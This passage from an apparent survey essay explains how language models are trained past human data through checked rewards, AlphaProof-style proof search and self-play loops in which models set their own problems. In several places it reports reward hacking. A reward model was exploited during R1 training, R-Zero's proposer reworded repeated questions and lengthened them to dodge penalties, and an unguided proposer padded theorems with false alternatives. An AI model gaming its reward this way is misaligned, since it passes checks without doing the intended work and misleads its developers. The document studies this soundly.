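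Self-labelling therefore draws out what pretraining on human text has put into a model, and it affects the three limits on human data differently. It can get past the judgement limit because text contains patterns that raters don't notice, as the blog posts showed. It reduces the need for human labels, but not for the human text that lets the model produce its own. The evidence that it can get past the imitation ceiling is weaker. A model might combine facts that no single writer had put together, and coherence could help it do so, but none of these experiments showed a model correcting an error shared by all of its sources.

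## Rewards from proof checkers, tests and known answers

Self-labelling lacks the outside check that the final score provides in Go. The closest equivalent for a language model is a checked reward, which comes from a procedure outside the model, such as running a proof checker, running a program's tests or comparing the output with a known answer.

These checks differ in how much people have to know beforehand. Comparing an answer with a known one works only if somebody has already answered the question. Tests require somebody to specify what a program should do, but nobody needs to have written the program already. A proof checker needs only a precise statement of the theorem, so it can reward a proof nobody has found before.

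*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that AI systems have improved themselves most where a formal checker supplied the reward, and least where models assessed themselves. The survey sorted papers largely by keyword, so its conclusion is rough, but it is consistent with the two systems described below.

### One training step

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe a widely used method, group relative policy optimization. For a mathematics problem, one step works like this:

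1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. DeepSeek used 16.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward r of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
3. The program calculates how far each answer's reward is above or below the group average, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much the rewards vary):

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

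4. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive A and lowers the probability of the rest.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. If only one answer is right, it scores 3.87 and the others score −0.26, so a right answer has a much larger effect when right answers are rare.

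If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a 15% chance of at least one success in a group of 16. At one in a thousand, the chance is 1.6%. Pretraining therefore matters a great deal to the method, because a model has to solve a problem occasionally before it can learn to solve it reliably.

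Two safeguards limit each update. Let ρ be an answer's new probability divided by its old one. Training maximises the group average of

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·KL

where "clip" means that values of ρ outside the range count as the nearest end of it. If ε were 0.2, training would gain nothing from raising a right answer's probability by more than 20% in one update. The KL term is the familiar penalty for moving away from a reference model. DeepSeek replaced that reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift without tying it permanently to the base model.

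DeepSeek-R1's training lacks much of AlphaGo Zero's loop. It uses no tree search, and it replaces the value estimate with a group average. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) explains that predicting the result from a partial answer is hard when the model may later contradict what it wrote at the start. Every token in an answer also gets the same credit, including tokens in false steps that preceded a right result. The training does keep AlphaGo Zero's external check on each finished attempt, which turned out to be enough for a pretrained model.

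### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero resembles AlphaGo Zero in both name and rationale. Guo and colleagues argue that a model trained to copy human reasoning can't do better than its examples, and won't explore ways of reasoning that people don't use. They therefore started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped the usual stage of training on demonstrations. They prompted the model to write its reasoning before its answer, but gave no advice on how to reason. They rewarded it only for getting the answer right and for following this format.

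Training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers, compared with the 4.9 million games AlphaGo Zero generated in its three-day run. On AIME 2024, the American school competition, the model's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average competitor's. Taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy to 86.7%.

The model also wrote much longer responses and increasingly went back to check its work or try another approach. The reward depended only on the final answer and the format, so these habits presumably spread because they led to more correct answers. Some of the improvement came from a higher length limit. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped.

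R1-Zero did without human-written reasoning examples at this stage, but a great deal of human data remained:

- DeepSeek pretrained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. The supplement acknowledges that this text included many worked solutions, and that some web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.
- The supplement lists 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 8,000 bugs to fix, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. People wrote most of them, although programs generated some of the logic problems. The list may be incomplete, because the number of steps and the stated 1.6 passes through the data imply about 208,000 problems.
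- Each mathematics question came with a reference answer, and each program had to pass a set of tests.

The mathematics questions average 122 tokens, so all 26,000 come to about 3 million tokens. The pretraining text is about 4.7 million times as large. The human reasoning demonstrations that DeepSeek left out would also have been tiny by comparison. R1-Zero is good evidence that a model can become good at mathematics without such demonstrations, but it is little evidence about whether a model needs human text.

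### Did the demonstrations hold the model back?

DeepMind never compared two Go programs that differed only in whether they started from human data. DeepSeek came a little closer to such a comparison when it built R1, a more polished model, from the same base model. It first trained the base on thousands of demonstrations (the second column below), then used reinforcement learning (the third), and then did further rounds of both to produce the final R1.

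| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Demonstrations only | Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics competition) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 65.9% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |
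| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 87.6% |

The fair comparison is between R1-Zero and the model trained first on demonstrations and then with one round of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero was better at mathematics and science, which fits the view that demonstrations hinder exploration. But it was worse at programming, which also had a checker, and far worse at following instructions.

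Even this comparison is imperfect, because the demonstrations were only partly human. R1-Zero wrote the original versions, which people and another model then rewrote in a more conversational style. DeepSeek also rewarded the second model in the comparison for keeping to one language, and found that this slightly lowered its performance. The results give some support to the idea that copying human reasoning can hold a model back, but the effect is modest and doesn't extend to every subject.

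The last two rows of the table show the limits of checked rewards. No program can compare an essay with a reference answer. Guo and colleagues avoided using a neural network to score reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit such scores during long training. They did use one to score R1's responses to general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because more training with it led to reward hacking.

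The checks used to train R1-Zero also have gaps. DeepSeek left out problems that ask for a proof, because a proof has no final answer to match. A model that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning still gets the full reward, and a random guess on a multiple-choice question with four options gets it a quarter of the time.

Known answers also become scarce as models approach the limits of what experts know. He et al. describe several attempts to get more of them from ordinary text. In one method, the model reasons about a passage and earns a reward if it correctly predicts what comes next. This turns trillions of tokens into questions with known answers. However, the text may be false, and pretraining has the same weakness. If every book said that the earth was flat, both methods would train the model to predict that claim.

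### AlphaProof: AlphaZero's method in a proof language

Proof checkers avoid both problems because they check every step and don't need a known answer. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind built AlphaProof by adapting AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero.

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. It starts with a statement and applies tactics, short commands that each carry out one step of the argument, such as splitting a goal into cases. After each tactic, Lean displays what remains to be proved. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks the finished proof.

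A network with 3 billion parameters takes the current state of the proof as input and, like AlphaGo Zero's network, returns suggested moves and a forecast, in this case of how many more tactics the proof will need. Each tactic lowers the score by one point, so a shorter proof scores higher.

AlphaProof's search chooses moves with almost the same formula as AlphaGo Zero's, but mathematics required some changes. A tactic can be any line of text, so the search can't list all the options. It samples some from the network, and samples more at points it visits often. Some tactics split a goal into parts that all need proofs. The search then favours the part that looks hardest, because the whole proof fails if any part does. AlphaProof has no opponent, so it never has to commit to a move and keeps extending a single tree until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

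Mathematics has no equivalent of Go's empty board, from which a program can reach every other position, so AlphaProof needed a large supply of problems. DeepMind collected about 1 million in ordinary language and used a version of its Gemini model to translate them into about 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem. The translations were often wrong. On a test set of 50 Olympiad problems, 60% were correct at the first attempt. A mistranslated problem can still be used for training, because it is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

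During training, a random choice determined whether AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement. The system favoured statements that AlphaProof had solved on some recent attempts but not others, and gave more search time to those it repeatedly failed to solve. This partly replaced the evenly matched opponent that self-play provides in Go. The network then learned to copy the tactics from successful proofs and disproofs. AlphaProof discarded its failed attempts, unlike AlphaGo Zero, which learned from lost games as well as won ones.

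The main training run took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's chips running for 20 days, and translating the problems took about 100,000 more. When AlphaProof can't solve a problem by searching, it can train on that problem. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases and generalisations, and AlphaProof runs its usual training loop on them. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. Zuo and colleagues use the same name for their majority-vote method, but in AlphaProof Lean checks every proof.

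| Method | Computing per problem | Past Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

(The Olympiad set leaves out geometry. The Putnam is an American competition for undergraduates.)

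Training on variants solved many more problems than search, but it used 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as the longer search. So the table doesn't show which would do better with equal computing power.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition, which only five human contestants solved. It trained for two to three days on variants of each problem it solved, whereas contestants have only hours. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind system, solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, equal to a silver medal and one point short of gold.

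People and other models did some of the work. Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. For problems that required an answer as well as a proof, Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems, which concern counting and arrangements. It solved only 20% of past Olympiad problems in combinatorics, compared with 73% in algebra and 76% in number theory. A lack of good training problems may be part of the reason, since Gemini's translations were less accurate in combinatorics (33%) than in algebra (81%).

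AlphaProof used human data at every stage. DeepMind pretrained the network on about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a library of mathematics that people have written in Lean. Those steps also made up 10% of the training examples throughout reinforcement learning. People also wrote the million original problems, translated about 2,500 of them to teach Gemini to translate, and supplied the Mathlib definitions and theorems that AlphaProof's proofs build on. But nobody had to supply a proof of any of the 80 million statements, and in this respect AlphaProof depended on people less than R1-Zero did.

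### Creating ability or selecting it

In reinforcement learning, a model can earn rewards only for answers it produces. Training might therefore only increase how often the model gives right answers that the base model already gave occasionally, without teaching it anything new.

Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared base models with versions trained on checked rewards, using pass@k (at least one right answer in k attempts). The trained models were clearly better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when both had many attempts. DeepSeek gives a similar explanation in its supplement, saying that pretraining enables the base model to write plausible solutions and reinforcement learning then picks out the good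 ones.

A calculation shows how the two curves can cross. If a model solves a problem with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

As an invented example, suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 90 problems in a set of 100, and no chance on the other 10. After training, the model has an 80% chance on each of 70 problems and no chance on the other 30. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 1.8% of the set on average and the trained model solves 56%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves 89.5% and the trained model solves 70%. Training makes the model far more useful to someone who wants one good answer, but it loses 20 problems that the base model could solve with enough attempts.

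Pass@k is good for detecting that loss, but it is a weaker guide to what a model understands, partly because a model can guess the right answer. Luck matters more as k grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning, so luck doesn't explain all of the correct answers.

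A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts the base model would eventually write every proof. Saying that it already had the ability would therefore be empty. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps, and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time. Its chance of completing the proof is 0.9^1000, or about 1 in 10^46, so nobody will ever see it succeed. If training raises the figure to 99.9% per step, the chance becomes 37%. Training only made the base model's most likely choice at each step more likely, but it gave the model a practical ability to complete the proof that it didn't have before.

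Several experiments have looked for problems that the base model can't solve in any realistic number of attempts. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, including logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model failed on every attempt. Liu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies stopped training too soon.

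In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan and colleagues first taught a model invented operations on strings of letters. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two operations, and the model learned to handle longer combinations than it had trained on. Training on worked examples of the same combinations didn't have this effect. Because the operations were invented, the model can't have seen the combinations in pretraining. This is strong evidence that checked rewards can teach a new skill, although the skill was very simple and the model had to know the individual operations first.

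AlphaProof allows a comparison without lucky guesses. By the end of training, it solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations each. Hubert and colleagues report that earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with vastly more search. Yue and colleagues found the opposite. The difference may be due to AlphaProof's training, which ran much longer, used far more problems and searched harder on the ones it kept failing. But the search had a limit, so an early version might still have succeeded with more.

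More recent work also supports the selection view in some cases. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained a language model on the records of programs that had learned board games by self-play. The records described the moves each program had considered and what would have followed, and the researchers replayed the moves to check them. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way raised its average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1 to 36.6. Board games contain little of the mathematics in those tests, so the training must have mainly helped the model use what it already knew or present its answers better, and a large benchmark gain does not prove that a model has learned new mathematics.

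Both sides seem to be right about different training runs. Brief training on problems the base model can sometimes solve mostly makes it more reliable. Longer training on harder problems can produce solutions the base model would almost never find, built from parts it already had.

### Proofs that nobody had found

In 2026, language models began to find proofs that solved famous open problems. No human text contained these proofs, so they test more directly than any benchmark with known answers whether imitating human text limits what models can do.

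According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the first came in May, when an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n, but the model showed that it can grow faster than that. In a comment OpenAI published, the mathematician Noga Alon called the answer surprising and said that every specialist in the area had thought about the problem.

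In October, OpenAI's models disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which held that no algorithm can solve all logic puzzles of a certain kind without a running time that grows exponentially. These puzzles ask whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a formula. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* notes that researchers widely believed the hypothesis and had based hundreds of papers on it.

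These two results are the best answer so far to the worry about errors that everyone shares. A majority vote among experts would have been wrong on both questions, as would a model that only predicted expert opinion. The models reached the right answers because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what people believe. The flat-earth example is still harder in one way, since people in that world take the earth's shape as a known fact, whereas mathematicians had labelled these statements as unproven, so the text gave reason to doubt them. Few other subjects have a checker that can show that a belief everyone shares is wrong.

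The same October announcement, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, included a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so they are typically much less concentrated than at their peak. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension on October 18, and a version in Lean followed the next day. The result also settles two other central problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, describes a newly constructed auxiliary equation as the key to the proof.

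On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read, and two groups of Lean experts confirmed it the next day. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written Lean's kernel separately in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others.

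Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that the experts also had to confirm that the Lean statement was the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof used no extra assumptions. A proof checker can't check whether a formal statement means what people intended, so people still have to judge that.

Alpöge worked with Claude on the proof for about six weeks, choosing which directions to pursue while Claude developed the arguments. He says that Claude far surpassed him in the final stages. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) adds that he started the search in a simpler setting, then moved it to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is evidence of what a model can do with an expert's guidance, but it is hard to say how much of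 that guidance was necessary.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have disclosed how it trained the models involved, so it is also unclear how much checked rewards contributed to these results. Training on proofs in Lean would be an obvious way to produce such abilities, as AlphaProof showed, but the models could have gained them in other ways. Using Lean to check a finished proof doesn't imply that the developers used it to supply rewards during training.

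The results show that these models learned from human text and still went beyond what people knew, as AlphaGo Master had done after learning from human games. This is true however the pass@k dispute is resolved, because the proofs are new whether training created the ability to find them or brought out something that pretraining had made possible.

These results don't show that the human data was unnecessary, and the models seem to have relied on it heavily. Alon wrote that the solution to Erdős's problem applied sophisticated tools from algebraic number theory, which people had developed. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, told Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*) that OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement than the Riemann hypothesis that the company had announced proving in early October, used many things that people had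 "toyed with" but had not put together. Anthropic described an earlier result of Claude's on the same subject as extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas. This resembles what Abreu and colleagues called skill generalization, in which a model combines pieces of knowledge from people who never combined them.

The Riemann proof may be different. Keating's first impression was that it took a completely different approach from the quasi-Riemann proof. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. A new connection would fit the pattern of combining human ideas, but a new type of mathematics would go well beyond it. Mathematicians can't yet say which one the proof uses, and Alpöge doesn't understand every argument in it.

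People had also posed all these problems, some of them decades before anyone could solve them. A proof checker can give the same reward for a correct proof of a trivial theorem as for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a system that learns from those rewards still needs a source of problems worth solving.

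## Models that set their own problems

A model learns almost nothing from problems it always solves or never solves, however accurate the checker is. In Go, an equally strong opponent kept the task at the right level. With language models, people usually have to write harder problems whenever a model masters the old ones. Several research groups have instead trained models to write their own problems, an approach often called "zero data". *LongZero* (2026), a recent example, traces the idea back to AlphaGo Zero.

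### The proposer and the solver

These systems usually have two roles. The proposer writes problems and the solver tries to solve them. A typical round works like this:

1. The proposer writes a problem, often after seeing some earlier ones as examples.
2. A program checks that the problem is usable and, in some systems, works out the answer.
3. The solver makes several attempts. Call the share that succeed s.
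4. The solver earns a reward for each success, and the proposer earns a reward that depends on s.
5. Training updates both roles, and the next round begins.

One network can play both roles with different prompts, or two copies of a network can take one each.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, set out the proposer rewards of several systems side by side. Absolute Zero uses

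reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

and R-Zero uses

reward = 1 − 2·|s − ½|, minus a penalty for repetition

| Share of attempts that succeed | 0 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 7/8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| R-Zero, before the penalty | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

R-Zero rewards the proposer most for problems that the solver solves half the time, and Absolute Zero rewards it most for the hardest problems that the solver still occasionally solves. Neither reward depends on what the problem is about, so a proposer can get a high reward for a problem that nobody would want solved.

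### Four systems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to write and solve puzzles about short Python programs. As proposer, the model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. For example, if the program doubles a number and adds 1, an input of 3 gives 7. As solver, the model may have to predict the 7, find an input that produces 7, or write the program after seeing several inputs and outputs. Python checks the answer by running the code. The system discards programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs when run twice. The researchers supplied one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged, but they say the model could have started without it.

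Absolute Zero training raised the 7-billion-parameter coding version of Qwen2.5 from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of coding and mathematics benchmarks. The next best model that started from the coding version scored 44.3. The best comparison model overall, trained on 57,000 human-selected mathematics problems, scored 48.6, but it started from the general version of Qwen2.5, from which Absolute Zero reached only 46.8. Human-selected problems also did slightly better on Llama 3.1 8B (20.5 against 19.2). Self-written problems were therefore roughly as useful as human ones, and which did better depended on the starting model.

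Training the proposer contributed less than the design suggests. In the general version, the average score fell by 1.4 points when the proposer was left untrained, and by 3 when it was no longer shown earlier problems as examples. The coding version gained more in mathematics (15.2 points) than in coding (5.0), although it had practised only on programs. Much of its mathematical ability must therefore have come from pretraining.

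R-Zero, also from 2025, has no outside checker. As *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes it, two copies of a base model act as proposer and solver, and the solver's most common answer to each question serves as the label. Here s is the share of attempts that give that answer, so it measures agreement rather than success. A badly worded question could earn the proposer the full reward if the solver read it one way in half its attempts and another way in the rest.

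Li and colleagues tested R-Zero with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth. Majority-vote labels can cause such a fall by reinforcing the model's usual mistakes, but repetitive questions also contributed.

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applied the loop to open-ended requests, which have no single right answer. A reward model, trained to predict which responses people prefer, scores the solver's responses. The proposer's reward is the negative of the solver's average score, so it rises when the solver does worse.

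This formula, unlike Absolute Zero's, doesn't drop to zero when a task is impossible. After 1,000 training steps, one of the proposer's requests was for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank of air, and after 1,500, another was for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. In some runs the exchange degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when code clearly didn't help.

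To address this, Kuba and colleagues had a fixed copy of the original model score each exchange out of seven for clarity and usefulness, and added that score to both rewards. The trained model, a Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, won 40.6% of comparisons with its original version, with GPT-4o as the judge. Because of ties, the original would win about a third against itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions gave almost the same result, 40.9%. Nobody wrote a request or rated a response during this training, but Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model's judgement still limits how good the solver can become.

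*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) came closest to AlphaGo Zero's method. Its models played zero-sum games: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a simple poker game played with a three-card deck) and a basic negotiation game. These games need no proposer, because the opponent provides the challenge and the rules decide the winner.

One model plays both sides. The first player at noughts and crosses has an advantage, so a win from that side is weaker evidence of good play. The researchers therefore compared each result with the recent average for the same game and the same side. Without this adjustment, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after about 200 training steps.

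A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model's score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0 to 44.5, while a copy that imitated 25,000 games by a larger model reached 39.7. A Llama model that had already learned to follow instructions gained only 2.0 points. Noughts and crosses always ends in a draw between good players, and Kuhn poker has few possible strategies, so neither game can keep getting harder as Go did. The games also involve very little of the mathematics and science in the benchmarks. As with Absolute Zero, the training probably mainly helped the model use what it already knew.

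| System | Source of the verdict | Human data that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Running the code | Pretraining on code and mathematics |
| R-Zero | The solver's majority vote | Pretraining |
| Language Self-Play | A reward model, plus a score from the original model | Pretraining, training to follow instructions, and the preferences behind the reward model |
| SPIRAL | The rules of each game | Pretraining, and the games themselves |

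"Zero data" means only that the last stage of training used no human-written problems or answers. All four systems started with a model trained on a very large body of human text, which was the source of the proposers' ideas.

### Why the loops stall

R-Zero penalises a proposer for repeating itself, but it compares only the wording of questions within the same batch. Li and colleagues showed how a proposer can get around this. One question might describe a farm with 10 chickens and rabbits that have 28 legs between them, and another a car park with 10 motorcycles and cars that have 28 wheels. The wording is different, but both questions come down to

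x + y = 10 and 2x + 4y = 28

and a solver that can answer one learns little from the other. The proposer can also return to old questions in a later batch. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare new questions with the most similar earlier ones, and it judged 71% of R-Zero's questions to be repeats at first and 84% later on.

The R-Diverse system has a coding model turn each question into a short program without the story details. It then penalises the proposer if the program resembles those for earlier questions, including questions from previous rounds. The solver also practises on some old questions so that it doesn't forget them. With the same 4-billion-parameter model, the average mathematics score kept rising for five rounds and reached 52.6.

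R-Diverse still uses majority-vote labels, so bad labels can't fully explain R-Zero's decline. The questions also became harder. When scored against GPT-4o's answers, the first-round solver got 55% of that round's questions right but only 41% of the fifth round's. Still, GPT-4o judged 53% of the final questions to be repeats, and the solver trained for only 75 steps over the five rounds, so a longer run might stall as well.

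Yu, Liang and colleagues found a different form of reward hacking in R-Zero. The variety of word pairs in its questions fell by almost half in the first 50 training steps. The variety then appeared to recover, but mainly because the questions had become much longer, and longer text contains more distinct word pairs. The questions also became harder for the solver, largely because of their length.

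Their remedy, R-Few, gives the proposer up to five human-written examples at a time, drawn from a pool of 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions from the web. The solver trains on both the human and the generated examples, and concentrates on questions of medium difficulty.

| Training | Qwen3 4B, average score | Qwen3 8B, average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.9 | 49.9 |
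| R-Zero, no human examples | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, about 2,300 human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, about 11,600 human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

A few thousand human examples kept the questions varied and of normal length. For the larger model, about 11,600 examples worked as well as the full collection, but for the smaller model the full collection was clearly better. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of better questions from the benefit of training the solver directly on human ones. It suggests that a small amount of human data can help a lot in keeping a proposer's questions from drifting.

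### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran a self-play loop for much longer. They used formal proof, where Lean checks every answer, so wrong labels could not explain a plateau. They concluded that proposers learn to exploit the reward for difficulty. Over a long run, a proposer writes needlessly complicated problems that the solver gets right only some of the time and that don't help it solve other problems, and learning levels off.

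The remedy was a third role, the guide, which scores the proposer's problems. All three roles started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that had already trained extensively on Lean proofs. The aim was to solve as many as possible of 3,323 target problems. Each round had these steps:

1. The solver attempts every target eight times.
2. For each target that the solver has never solved, the proposer writes a simpler, related theorem.
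3. The solver attempts each new theorem eight times.
4. The guide scores each new theorem for relevance to its target and for clarity.
5. The solver trains on its correct proofs, leaving out problems that it solved more than half the time. The proposer trains on the reward

R = R_solve × R_guide

R_solve is 1 − s, but it is 0 if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. If the solver proves a theorem in 2 of 8 attempts, R_solve is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. With a guide score of 0.8 out of 1, the reward is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. A harder theorem, which the solver proves in 1 of 8 attempts, has an R_solve of 0.875, but if it is contorted and the guide scores it at 0.2, its reward is 0.175. Because the two scores are multiplied, an irrelevant theorem gets a low reward even if its difficulty is right.

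The guide's marks ranged from 0 to 8, with up to 5 for relevance, up to 2 for a simple conclusion and 1 for having no unnecessary assumptions. A very complicated conclusion reduced the total to 0. The researchers then rescaled the combined rewards within each batch.

After 200 rounds, the system had solved more of the targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model almost 100 times as large. The comparison favours the smaller model, which had about 1,600 attempts at each target over the whole run and needed to succeed only once, while the larger model had four attempts at each.

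A comparison with plain reinforcement learning on the same targets is more informative. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets each method had solved so far, and estimated that self-play would eventually level off 7% higher than plain reinforcement learning. Plain reinforcement learning left 1,346 targets unsolved after generating 4 million outputs. The self-play system solved almost 10% of these, but it generated twice as many outputs in total. A second run of plain reinforcement learning would probably have solved a few of them too, since luck partly determines which problems a run misses.

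Without the guide, the estimated limit fell from 67.1% of the targets to 65.5%, a small difference given that the fitted limits are uncertain by about 1.1 points. But over 80% of the proposer's theorems now ended in a conclusion of the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10% of the targets, and the proposer's conclusions became nearly ten times as long as those of the targets. The solver can prove "A or B or C" by proving only one of the three, so a proposer could make a theorem harder by adding false alternatives, without adding any useful mathematics. The unguided proposer produced more solvable theorems than the guided one, but the solver proved fewer targets.

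Showing the proposer the unsolved targets mattered more than the guide did. When Bailey and colleagues removed both, the system did no better than plain reinforcement learning. They also tried a proposer that saw the targets but stayed fixed during the run, much like the Gemini model that writes variants for AlphaProof. The fixed proposer helped, but less than a trained one, even when the trained one had no guide, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the fixed proposer wrote. Absolute Zero had done almost as well with an untrained proposer, perhaps because a fixed proposer takes time to run out of useful problems.

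The solver can also stall the loop, even when every label is correct. With a different reinforcement learning method, the solver's output became so predictable that it solved most problems either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and the system did no better than the same method without self-play.

People contributed to this system. The targets came mostly from a collection of mathematics problems, from school to undergraduate level, that earlier researchers had translated into Lean automatically. During a long test run, Bailey and colleagues also read the generated theorems, looked for flaws and adjusted the guide's instructions by hand so that it would mark those flaws down. The guide didn't train during self-play. Bailey and colleagues expect it would have to for the hardest problems, because the theorems that make good stepping stones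 change as the solver improves.

### From problems to environments

Other researchers have extended the loop beyond written problems. *MM-Zero* (2026) adds a role that writes code to draw pictures, so a model can set itself visual questions. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models that search for information. It reports that earlier self-play methods often did poorly on open-domain questions because they lacked varied data and tools.

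In the most ambitious version, *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, August 2026), the proposer writes whole environments, which are programs that respond to a series of actions and give a reward. An environment might be a word-guessing game, or a simulated database that the solver has to update through a set of tools.

SPADE's proposer also writes a hint for each environment, and part of its reward is

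average score with the hint − average score without it

In one environment about audio settings, the solver averaged 0.65 with the hint and 0.30 without, a difference of 0.35. An impossible task scores 0 on this measure because the hint doesn't help, and so does an easy one, because the solver doesn't need it. A game of pure chance with a 50% success rate would also score about 0, but it would earn the maximum under R-Zero's formula. SPADE gives the hint measure a weight of 0.4 in the proposer's reward, and the other 0.6 depends on keeping the solver's success rate between 40% and 60%.

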